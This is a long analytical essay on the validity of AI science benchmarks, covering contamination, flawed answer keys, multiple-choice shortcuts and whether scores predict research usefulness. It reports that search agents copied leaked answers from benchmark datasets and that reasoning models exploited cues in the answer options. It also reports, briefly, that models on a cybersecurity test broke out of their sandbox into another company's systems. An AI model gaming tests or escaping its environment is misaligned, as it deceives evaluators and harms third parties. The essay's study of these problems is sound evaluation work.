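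The third option is a private set of questions. HLE has one, and Scale Labs states that the organisers use it periodically to check whether models have overfitted to the public questions. But a private set can't be reused indefinitely. The organisers have already moved some of HLE's private questions into HLE-Rolling, and testing a closed model means sending the questions to its developer's servers.

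### What a six-point gap could mean

If a model answers 90% of the public questions correctly and 84% of a matched set of new ones, prior exposure to the public questions might explain all of the 6-point gap or none of it. Chance or a difference in difficulty could also produce a gap of that size.

With 198 questions in each set, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.90 × 0.10/198 + 0.84 × 0.16/198) ≈ 0.034,

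or 3.4 points. The 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 12.6 points, so chance could explain the whole gap. With 1,000 questions in each set it would run from 3.1 to 8.9, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. Rewording the same 198 questions also helps, because each question then serves as its own comparison. If the model loses 16 correct answers after the rewording and gains 4, the gap is again 6 points but its standard error is only 2.2.

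To estimate the effect of difficulty, an evaluator needs test-takers who have seen neither set, such as people or a model that predates the public questions. If an older model scores 60% on the public set and 57% on the new one, the public set is somewhat easier. On the S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same difference in difficulty would raise a score of 84% only to 85.6%. Difficulty would then account for 1.6 points of the 6-point gap and exposure for up to 4.4, or about three-quarters. If the new questions were easier than the public ones, exposure could account for more than 6 points.

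A lot of memorisation can also produce only a small gap. If exposure caused the whole 6-point gap, and the model would otherwise have scored 84%, remembered answers could help only on the 16% of questions it would have missed. To gain 6 points, it must have remembered the answers to 6/16, or 37.5%, of the public questions, assuming it remembered easy and hard ones equally often.

Even with larger sets, real gaps between public and private scores are hard to interpret. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Most models scored higher on the public half, and the difference (public minus private) ranged from −0.8 to 9.6 points. An easier public half would explain why nearly every model scored higher on it, but not why the average difference was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and only 3.8 for open-source models. The paper treats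 the gaps as a signal to monitor, not as evidence of memorisation.

### Agents that look up the answers

Contamination by search is easier to study because evaluators can often read the list of pages an agent opened. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search agents from Perplexity and counted how often an agent's sources included a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. They ran HLE once and GPQA's 448 questions four times.

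| Agent | HLE: questions with a copy found | GPQA: answers with a copy found |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 84 of 2,500 (3.4%) | 42 of 1,792 (2.3%) |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 86 of 2,497 (3.4%) | 34 of 1,792 (1.9%) |
| Sonar Deep Research | 80 of 2,379 (3.4%) | 74 of 1,781 (4.2%) |

In some cases the agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in the dataset and submitted that instead. On HLE, Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate on questions for which it had found a copy. Those questions might have been easier, so the team reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Even if this means 15 percentage points, these questions make up only 3.4% of the exam, so the effect on the overall score is about 0.5 points (0.034 × 15).

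Hugging Face is only one possible source of leaked answers. In another run, the team let the agents see only pages from before each benchmark's release. HLE scores fell, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research, but stayed well above those without any search. The agents therefore found a lot of legitimate help, and perhaps some leaked answers on other sites. The date filter may have let some newer pages through, as El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) warn in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, a study of forecasting tests. GPQA scores barely changed under any of these conditions, including no search at all, so looking up answers can't explain much of models' performance on that benchmark.

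In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the web pages themselves. Their main agent, Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, scored 15.4% on 149 medical questions from HLE without search and 24.8% with it. They report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%. This matches the difference between the agent's score with search on all 149 questions and its score on the 77 whose search results included no suspicious web address (20.8%). But many of the suspicious addresses did not reveal an answer. The agent opened a page with the actual answer for only three questions, and got all three right. If it would otherwise have missed them, they account for 2 of the 9.4 points it gained from searching. The automatic check may have missed some leaks, since it caught 83% of those that people found on another medical test.

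Models with web search find leaked answers far more often for older exams. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of US medical licensing questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks could hardly have raised its score.

The obvious remedy, cutting off web access, can fail with capable agents. Angulo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into another company's systems. Investigators disagree about whether the break-in gave the models access to an answer key.

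### Scores above the ceiling

A score clearly above the ceiling would suggest that a model had memorised the answer key. Otherwise, it could match wrong answers in the key only by luck or by making the same mistakes as the questions' writers.

GPQA Diamond scores are not high enough to show that models have memorised the answers. The best score, 96.3%, is at the low end of the estimated range for the ceiling, and that estimate assumes that no model memorised wrong answer keys. An independent audit could test this assumption. If specialists found 20 wrong keys among the 198 questions, the ceiling would be about 90%. A model that missed only seven questions would then have matched at least 13 wrong keys, which would be very hard to explain without memorisation. If the specialists found only four wrong keys, the same score would not be evidence of memorisation.

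HLE's best scores are well below its ceiling, but the corrected version by Zhai and colleagues makes a similar test possible. A model that had memorised the original key should do well on the faulty questions before the corrections and badly afterwards. All seven models instead did better after the corrections. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, matched 20% of the original answers and 50% of the corrected ones. It therefore can't have remembered and used more than 20% of the original answers to these questions, and the other models matched fewer. This limit is loose, since if Opus 4.6 had remembered 20% of the whole exam, its 39% score would include 15 points from memory, but most of the score must have come from elsewhere.

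Gains on private tests are also evidence against memorisation as the main cause of progress. Official scores on CritPt, whose solutions are almost all secret, rose from 12.6% for GPT-5 with tools to 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. Developers can still train models on similar problems or tune them repeatedly when the answers are secret, so these results are much stronger evidence against leaked answers than against training aimed at the tests.

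### What developers disclose

Developers have for years reported checks for overlap between training data and test questions. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) lists the reports on GPT-4, Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA 2 among those that stress the need for such checks. Anthropic includes a section on decontamination in a recent system card, the report that accompanies a new model. For HLE, it has also described blocking websites and checking what its models retrieved. Without the training data, outsiders can't check how well these procedures worked.

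Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine 41 documents, 21 from seven organisations that release models or benchmarks and 20 papers on evaluation. No document addressed all five routes in their scheme: copied questions, source material, later discoveries, familiar patterns and answers found during the test. Only 13% stated how much effort and computing power went into drawing out the model's performance. These percentages are rough because the coders often disagreed about which items applied to a document. The team proposes publishing a short form with every score, on which a developer may enter "unknown". Outside evaluators of closed models will often have to give that answer about copied questions.

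## Experiments on what the questions measure

A model that has never seen a question can still answer it correctly without the ability that people credit it with. Suppose a company announces that its model reasons like a graduate scientist, and cites a score of 95% on GPQA Diamond. Even with a sound answer key and no leaked answers, several things would have to be true before the score supported that claim:

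- The model works out its answers from the question, and doesn't find them by comparing the options.
- The questions need reasoning, and a good memory for facts isn't enough.
- The questions cover the range of things graduate scientists reason about (content validity).
- Models that do well on this test also do well on other tests of scientific reasoning (convergent validity), and the match is closer than with tests of something else, such as factual knowledge (discriminant validity).

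The terms come from psychological testing, and *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies them to AI. Researchers have tested the first condition most directly, by changing the question format and checking whether the scores change.

### How options can give an answer away

In one made-up question, two blocks of mass *m*₁ and *m*₂ sit on a frictionless surface with a spring of stiffness *k* between them, and the solver must find the angular frequency at which they oscillate.

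- A: √(*k*/(*m*₁ + *m*₂))
- B: √(*k*/*m*₁)
- C: √(*k*(*m*₁ + *m*₂)/(*m*₁*m*₂))
- D: √(*m*₁*m*₂/(*k*(*m*₁ + *m*₂)))

D has units of time, so it can't be a frequency. B changes if the two blocks swap places, which should make no difference. A falls to zero if one block is enormous, but the other block would still oscillate, as if attached to a wall. That leaves C, which the test-taker has found without writing down an equation of motion. Checking units, symmetry and extreme cases is real physics, and physicists do it routinely, but it is much easier than deriving the formula and works only because the answer options supply a formula to check.

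Other cues have nothing to do with the subject. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) give an example from MMLU-Pro in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. The question is about the total entropy change when a gas expands reversibly at constant temperature. The official answer is zero, since the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Zero is also the only one of the ten options without a unit. Models don't necessarily use such cues, though. Gemma 3 27B calculated only the gas's entropy gain, about 2.9 J/K, and picked the nearest option, 3.2.

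To measure how much such cues help, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the right option without seeing the question. It got 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. It got 34% on SuperGPQA, where guessing gives about 10%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SuperGPQA* describes that test as an AI-assisted expansion of GPQA with 26,529 questions in 285 disciplines. The training taught the model patterns in how each test's options were written, and without it the model got 23% on MMLU-Pro. GPQA's makers took explicit steps to limit these cues, so its options probably reveal less about the answer.

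Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. When the models saw only the answer options, every reasoning model did better than every model that doesn't reason before answering, and the best, Qwen3-32B, beat guessing by 13 points. But *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that reasoning for much longer hardly raised accuracy on the options alone.

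Some of this success is harmless. A physicist who saw only the four formulas above could guess the question and then answer it. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed questions, therefore also has models reconstruct the hidden question. It flags a shortcut only if a model chooses the right option but reconstructs the wrong question.

### Scores without options

In a more direct experiment, Chandak and colleagues removed the answer options from GPQA Diamond and had models write their own answers. Many of the questions make no sense without the options or have more than one right answer, so two of the researchers reviewed all 198 and kept 126. Another AI model then compared each written answer with the official one, and its grades matched those of human graders about as well as the human graders' matched each other. Accuracy fell by more than 20% across the 17 models, and the best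 scored 60%.

A drop of that size could arise if a model can derive the answer to 60% of the questions and rule out two of the four options on the rest. It would score 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 80% with the options and 60% without them. Blind guessing on the rest would raise the score from 60% to 70% (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25), which is half of the difference, and partial knowledge would account for the other half.

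Raman and colleagues report a much larger effect. Across all their benchmarks combined, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with answer options than without them. Some of that gap comes from their grading program, which deliberately penalises excess precision. If the official answer is 2.9, the program marks 2.88 as wrong, whereas Chandak and colleagues accepted anything within 1%. The smaller drop found by Chandak and colleagues is the better estimate for GPQA.

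Removing the answer options can also change the question. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a GPQA Diamond question to which any energy well above 10⁻⁷ electronvolts is a correct answer, but only one of the four options is large enough. Grading the open version therefore requires a rule for which answers to accept, rather than a single correct option. The paper's team had GPT-4o write these rules, which adds a new source of error.

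These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the 60% figure doesn't establish a limit for current ones. Eliminating wrong options can't explain the progress on CritPt, which has no multiple-choice questions, or most of the progress on HLE, where about three-quarters of the questions aren't multiple choice.

### Twenty options in place of four

In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) made it harder for models to answer GPQA questions by elimination, without changing the questions or the answer key. They put questions on the same topic in groups of five, combined each group's 20 options into one list, and had the model match each question with its answer. A model that recognises the right answers should lose no accuracy in this format. They call any accuracy a model loses the "elimination credit".

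The credit includes lucky guesses, because a blind guess is right one time in four on the original test and one time in 20 on the pooled one. The last column of this table removes that luck by correcting both scores for guessing.

| Model | Four options | Pooled options | Loss | Loss after correction for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.7% | 81.2% | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65.5% | 50.8% | 14.7 | 5.8 |
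| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.8% | 56.6% | 8.2 | −1.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.1% | 37.6% | 13.5 | 0.5 |

Most of the loss disappears after the correction. The corrected figures are probably too low, since a model can often tell which of the 20 options could belong to a question and guess among those. Still, they suggest that skilled elimination adds a few points on GPQA and that luck adds more. The ranking of the eleven text models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.94). Eltahir and colleagues ran the models with extended reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so the result may not hold for models that use thousands of tokens to compare options.

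### Removing the right answer

Another way to test whether models answer by elimination is to delete the correct option. Someone who picks the least bad option instead of solving the problem won't notice that the right answer is missing. Raman and colleagues replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct", and in a quarter of four-option questions the option they replaced was the right one. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose the new option in 58% of the cases where it was correct and in only 6% of the others. When Eltahir and colleagues removed answers from the GPQA pools and allowed "none" as a response, Gemini 3.8 Flash still gave an answer to 38% of the questions whose answers had been removed.

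The effect can be very large on easier exams. *None of the Others* (2025) replaced the right option with "None of the other answers" on MMLU and a set of Spanish university entrance questions, and accuracy fell by 10% to 92.5%, depending on the model. The paper concludes that the models with the largest drops rely almost entirely on memory.

A model that chooses a wrong option when the right one is missing may still be able to solve the problem. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) prints GPT-5-mini's reasoning on a problem about an infinite series. The model calculated the same value whether or not the right option was listed. When the right option was missing, it chose the closest remaining one, although the instructions allowed it to abstain and the scoring penalised wrong answers. It could do the mathematics but failed to say that none of the options fit. Recognising that no option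 fits is a different ability from solving the problem, and a scientist's assistant needs both.

### The order of the options

GPQA Diamond's source file lists the correct answer first for every question, so an evaluator who forgets to shuffle the options will reward any model that favours option A. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a study that made this mistake with human participants, who chose the first option 38% of the time on GPQA and 21% of the time on other tests. Because the first option was always correct on GPQA, the 38% is also their accuracy, though the paper treats the result as a sign of bias towards the first position.

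*Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reordered GPQA Diamond's answer options and moved the correct answer to different positions. Models' scores mostly shifted by more than 5 percentage points, or about ten questions.

The newest models seem less sensitive to order. On law school admission questions, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that shuffling changed frontier models' results on 0.5% to 6.2% of the questions, and small models' on 25% to 30%. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tamba on four models in which order effects were detectable only at accuracies of roughly 60% to 95%. Above that range, models make too few errors for a pattern to show. Order effects are therefore a reason to distrust small differences in older GPQA scores, but they matter little for models scoring 96%.

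### Recall, calculation and inference

The second condition was that the questions need reasoning. GPQA and HLE label their questions by subject, not by the kind of thinking they need, so the evidence is indirect. Han and colleagues found that web search raised agents' scores on HLE but barely changed them on GPQA. Missing facts therefore seem to limit models' scores more on HLE than on GPQA.

Question-level results show that HLE contains very different kinds of questions. The Stanford AIMS Lab's page on the exam collects verdicts for 19 models and systems on 1,792 questions, covering 39% of the possible model-question pairs. One question that none of the tested models solved requires the test-taker to infer the structures of three reaction products from their formulas and spectra. Another, which 44% solved, is about which of six actors appeared together in television series between 2017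 and 2022. The first resembles a chemist's work and the second is mostly a matter of searching a film database, but both count equally towards the score.

On GPQA Diamond the differences between subjects are large. *DualResearch* (2025) reports results for an agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini that work out as follows:

| Subject | Questions | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 81 | 94% |
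| Biology | 19 | 14 | 74% |
| Chemistry | 93 | 66 | 71% |
| All | 198 | 161 | 81% |

Chemistry accounts for 27 of the 37 errors. OpenAI's o1 showed the same pattern a year earlier. The description "reasons like a graduate scientist" would have fit these models' results in physics but overstated their results in chemistry. The chemistry questions may be harder, or models may be worse at chemistry. Telling which would require experts' scores by subject.

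### One factor behind many scores

Models' scores on GPQA mostly track their scores on tests of other things, which suggests that GPQA doesn't measure scientific reasoning in particular. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analysed 19 models' scores on GPQA Diamond and four tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and found that a single number per model accounted for 90% of the variation. In people, the general factor in intelligence tests, known as *g*, usually accounts for 40% to 60%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks.

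Factor analysis starts from correlations. If *n* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, the largest component accounts for a share

(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*

of the variation. With five tests, 90% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.88. In practice, anyone who knows a model's results on four of the tests can predict its result on the fifth rather well. This is also why Epoch AI can combine dozens of benchmarks into one index.

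Correlated benchmark scores don't establish that models have one underlying ability. Shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged four to sixteen because both increase with age, but the correlation nearly vanishes among ten-year-olds. Benchmark scores may likewise correlate because models differ in size, age and training budget, and because developers try to improve everything at once. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) recounts an early factor analysis of 29 models in which the main factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. That analysis also found three related factors instead of one. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical and not cognitive.

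Factor analysis also can't detect a weakness that all models share. If every model scored exactly 25 points lower in chemistry than in physics, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested discriminant validity directly, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on "reasoning" benchmarks matched rankings on "knowledge" benchmarks about as closely as they matched rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. The study then predicted individual right and wrong answers, using either one ability score per model or a separate score for each model on each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, separate scores improved the prediction by 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. By this measure, reasoning benchmarks were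 no more distinct from knowledge benchmarks than from each other.

Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings better than a shared subject did, mainly because benchmarks with an AI judge resembled each other. Multiple-choice and exact-match tests were harder to tell apart, which is mildly reassuring about GPQA's multiple-choice format. Desai and colleagues didn't remove the general factor before making these comparisons. Reasoning and knowledge may be distinct abilities that improve together in today's models. If so, the scores can't separate them, whatever the questions require.

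### A review of 445 benchmarks

Benchmark papers often don't check what their questions measure. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published at six leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2024, and 29 expert reviewers assessed 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. About 78% defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, 32% compared models with people, and 16% used statistical tests or gave estimates of uncertainty. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

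Their eight recommendations are to define the ability, measure it and nothing else, choose representative questions, acknowledge the limits of reused material, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors, and justify the claim that the test is valid. For a set of school mathematics problems, for example, they suggest rating how much reading and how much logic each problem requires. Users of GPQA or HLE could rate questions in the same way for recall, calculation and inference.

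The questions in both science benchmarks are unrepresentative by design, because the selection rules produce nothing close to a random sample of graduate science.

The percentages are approximate because reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, and its coverage ends before HLE came out.

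### Prediction without a pure measure

A test can help someone choose a model without isolating one ability. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn's condition that need not correlate with each other. Doctors don't need it to measure a single thing called "health". On this view, a GPQA score mixes knowledge, reasoning and test technique, and it is useful if models with higher scores are more useful to scientists. The format experiments are compatible with this, since pooling the options lowered models' GPQA scores by up to 15 points but left their order almost unchanged. Raman and colleagues also found that multiple choice is a good proxy for performance without options, provided that the model finishes its reasoning before it sees the options.

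The reply is good, but it supports a weaker claim than the company's. A predictive test can justify saying that one model will probably help a user more than another, but not that a model reasons like a graduate scientist, which is a claim about how the model gets its answers.

The prediction might also fail when developers start optimizing for the test. So one way to decide between the two views is to train a model on many GPQA-style questions and see whether its performance in scientific work rises along with its score. If both rise, the mixture that GPQA measures is useful in itself, and it doesn't matter much that it is a mixture. If only the score rises, as Spiesberger and colleagues found when they trained a model on reworded story puzzles, the earlier correlation came from something else that good models had in common.

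A second experiment, which needs no training, would give the same laboratory data to models that have different GPQA scores, say 80% and 90%, but the same average on a range of other benchmarks. If the higher scorers analyse the data better, GPQA scores contain information about scientific ability in particular. If they don't, a programming test would have predicted the models' usefulness just as well.

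## Whether question scores predict performance in research

Some evidence comes from several models that are almost tied on GPQA Diamond and have also attempted Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of tasks that scientists drew from their own research. If GPQA scores predicted how useful models at this level are in research, these models should do about equally well on the tasks.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench-Science |
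|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.2% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.4% | 10.5% |

The first two GPQA scores are from Artificial Analysis and the other two are from Vals AI. The research scores are from *Terminal-Bench-Science*, a leaderboard page by Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the research tasks more than five times as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash, but part of that gap may be because Flash ran in a different agent program and at a lower effort setting. GPT-5.6 Sol is a better comparison because it ran in the same program as Astra at the same setting. It scored one point lower than Astra on GPQA and succeeded a third as often on the research tasks.

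Now that GPQA Diamond is saturated, its scores have no room to reflect a difference as large as the one between Sol and Astra.

### Research tasks in a terminal

A Terminal-Bench-Science task may require an analysis, a simulation or a proof. One task is to classify 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained, using a melt season of satellite data and a protocol written by experts. A GPQA question on the subject might describe one lake and offer four possible drainage mechanisms. The agent in the Greenland task must first work out from the data what happened to each lake.

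Researchers made 920 proposals, and reviewers approved 464 of them. According to the Terminal-Bench team, contributors then built 386 tasks, and 70 of them were included in the first release in August 2026. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score at that point, 30.0%. GPT-6 Astra, which came out six weeks after Opus 5, scored more than twice that.

The jump probably overstates the progress, because reviewers had filtered the tasks to be hard for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A new model that was no better than Opus 5 overall but failed on different tasks would have scored above 30%.

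The error margins on the leaderboard are also too narrow. Astra's score is listed as 68.1% ± 3.2, which is one standard error for 210 independent attempts. But Astra made three attempts at each of 70 tasks, and an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. If the three attempts at each task always had the same result, the standard error would be 5.6 points. The added uncertainty matters most for comparisons between fields. Astra completed 80% of the mathematical tasks and 60% of those in the life sciences, but with only 17 and 19 tasks respectively, chance could explain the gap.

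### A research problem worked through

OpenAI's *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the written-exam format and has two parts. Former olympiad medallists and team coaches wrote 100 short-answer problems, and working scientists wrote 60 research problems, each meant to take a specialist at least three to five hours. OpenAI keeps several hundred more questions private to check for contamination. GPT-5.2, the best model when the benchmark appeared in January 2026, scored 77% on the olympiad part and 25% on the research part.

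One of the research problems concerns waves in a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from their atoms. In a magnetic field the electrons circle at a frequency Ω, and the task is to find the frequency ω of waves that travel across the field. The exact answer involves an infinite sum, with one term for each multiple of Ω, and the problem lets the solver keep only the first two terms. Writing *x* for (ω/Ω)², this leaves

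1 = *a*/(*x* − 1) + *b*/(*x* − 4),

where *a* and *b* depend on the plasma's density and temperature. Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation:

*x*² − (5 + *a* + *b*)*x* + 4 + 4*a* + *b* = 0.

The solver must then check this against the known result for a cold plasma. There, *b* is zero and *a* equals a measure of density, *p*, so the solution of interest is *x* = 1 + *p*. Next comes the first correction for heat. If μ is a small number that rises with temperature, *a* becomes about *p*(1 − μ) and *b* about *p*μ, and the solution becomes

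*x* ≈ 1 + *p* − 3*p*μ/(3 − *p*).

For *p* = 1 and μ = 0.1, heat lowers *x* from 2 to 1.85.

A multiple-choice version might list four formulas for the cold plasma, and a solver could rule out some of them by checking extreme cases. In OpenAI's rubric, the cold-plasma result is worth one point out of ten. Other points are for the general equation, the heat correction and the condition under which a wave grows instead of dying away. The solver has to carry an approximation through several stages, and an early mistake spoils the later ones. Even so, the problem states which approximation to use, and its author already knew the answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does less to test the ability to come up with ideas.

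A response passes if GPT-5, another AI model, gives it at least seven points. GPT-5.2's score of 25% is therefore the share of its responses that passed, not the share of the work it can do. A model that earned six points on every problem would score 0%, and one more point on each would raise its score to 100%. The team tested no people, so it isn't clear how well a specialist would do. They also discarded or rewrote problems that OpenAI's own models solved, and expect the benchmark to be biased against those models.

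Some of the missing points may be due to flaws in the rubric. In a sample chemistry problem, the task is to explain how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel compound affects its properties. The rubric gives points for describing rings with 16 and 17 electrons and their reactions with two particular chemicals, none of which appear in the problem. The sample response discusses rings with 18, 20 and 22 electrons. A chemist who hadn't read about the specific compounds the problem's author had in mind could easily have done the same.

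### Questions and projects from the same research

These tests don't show whether a model that answers questions about a research task can also do the task. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested both abilities. Panels of experts in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics broke their own research projects into 43 "scenarios", such as predicting the product of a reaction. They then collected 1,125 questions on these scenarios, some written by hand and others generated from scientific databases. The projects, scenarios and questions together make up the Scientific Discovery Evaluation.

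The best models scored 71% in biology, 60% in chemistry, 75% in materials science and 60% in physics. GPT-5, which scored highest in materials science and physics, had scored 86% on GPQA Diamond. Song and colleagues treat this gap as evidence that exam performance doesn't carry over to discovery. But the scores could also be lower because the questions are harder. Song and colleagues describe some scenarios as effectively impossible for experts without software.

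The variation within each field is more informative. GPT-5 scored 85% on planning how to make a molecule but only 23% on working out a molecule's structure from its magnetic resonance spectrum. Both count as chemistry, so an average chemistry score would mislead anyone choosing a model for either task. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high added seven points in chemistry but two or fewer in the other fields.

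The team tested models on eight research projects, and question scores only partly predicted the results. Each project was a loop in which the model proposed a candidate, such as a molecule, a simulation calculated its properties, and the model used the results to propose better ones. GPT-5 did well both on questions about algebra, gene editing and the properties of molecules and on the corresponding projects. All the models did badly on questions in condensed matter physics, and most failed to beat a standard search algorithm on a project in that area.

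Two projects went against the pattern. No model was good at predicting the electronic properties of metal complexes (molecules built around a metal atom), yet three models needed no more than 100 proposals to find the complex, out of 1.37 million candidates, whose electrons shift most easily in an electric field. In retrosynthesis (planning backwards from a target molecule to available ingredients), the models scored well on single-step questions but could not beat older specialised software at planning whole routes. GPT-4o, the oldest, did best of these models, mostly because the newer ones wrote more invalid molecular formulas.

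Errors affect the two tasks differently, which would explain both results. In the search for metal complexes, the simulation filters out bad proposals and only the best one counts. A model whose proposals are good 5% of the time has a 99% chance of producing at least one good proposal in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). A synthesis route, however, fails if any step fails. A model with an 85% chance of getting each step right completes five steps 44% of the time (0.85⁵) and ten steps 20% of the time. A model with a given question score can therefore succeed in a project where bad attempts can be discarded and fail in one where every step must work.

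This evidence covers eight projects, one search method and a few models from 2025, with simulations in place of experiments. That is too little to estimate how strongly question scores predict project results. It does show that a model can do well on a project despite low question scores, or badly despite high ones, and that no model led in every project.

### When different models make the same mistake

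Models from different developers tended to do well and badly on the same scenarios. In chemistry and physics, the scores of any two of the four leading models (GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) had a correlation above 0.8. All four models also gave the same wrong answer to four of 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous crystals. If each model missed a quarter of the questions independently of the others, all four would miss the same question about once in 256.

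Song and colleagues suspect that the developers' similar training data is the cause. A faulty answer key would produce the same pattern, because good models would agree with each other and disagree with the key. Checking the four questions by hand would show which explanation is right.

The team also collected 86 of the questions that leading models got wrong most often, two from each scenario, so low scores on this subset are expected. GPT-5 Pro, which costs about 12 times as much as GPT-5, correctly answered nine that every other model missed, so the answer keys for at least those nine are probably correct.

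If the shared errors are real, a second company's model is a less useful check on the first one's answer than a scientist might hope. Agreement between four models that learned from much the same text is weaker evidence than agreement between four independent experts, especially on questions that are hard for all four models.

### What scientists report

Evidence from actual use is less artificial than test results, but also less controlled. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas et al., 2026) combined a survey of 637 scientists with 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and an inventory of specialised scientific models. The scientists reported that AI saves them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spend on more research.

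*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) also reports that about 44% of the scientists said AI had shifted their main bottleneck to later stages, such as physical experiments, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. If the seven hours saved don't already account for this checking, such a scientist gains at most about five hours.

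The survey can't show how much more science gets done. Respondents estimated the hours themselves, there was no comparison group without AI, and the organisers recruited through online panels, which may attract frequent users. Some of the benefit also comes from specialised models that aren't tested on GPQA, such as those that predict protein structures. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use the specialised models for predictions in their field, and general models for coding, analysis and writing.

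Usage records suggest that scientists use general models more for supporting work than for discovery. In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request required more expertise. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to a summary by Business Science Daily, *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the main finding was that scientists use Claude most where it already performs well, and not for the tasks they consider most important for discovery. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each studied the use of their own products, and all three have an interest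 in showing that AI helps science.

A simple formula explains why large gains at a desk can produce small gains overall. If a share *c* of a project is work that AI makes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

1/((1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*)

times faster. If half the time goes on reading, coding and analysis, and AI makes that half four times faster, the project runs 1.6 times faster. If desk work is only a fifth of the project, as it might be in a study with animals, the gain is 1.18 times, and even an infinitely fast model could not raise it above 1.25. A perfect score on a science exam wouldn't change that limit. Anthropic's estimates follow the same pattern. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports a gain of about two times in computational fields with current AI, while laboratory work holds back biology and chemistry.

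### Documented cases in the laboratory and in theory

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes the best documented laboratory case. Two models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, designed binders, which are small proteins that latch onto a target protein, as many medicines do. The models chose where on each target the binder would attach, ran specialised design software, and selected 30 designs per target, with almost no human help after the initial instructions. Two outside companies then made and tested the proteins.

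Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound to their target, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that bound. Protein designers typically achieve a binding rate of 10% to 15%. For one target, a protein called RBX1, Mythos Preview's rate was 40%, compared with 3.7% for entrants in an earlier public competition.

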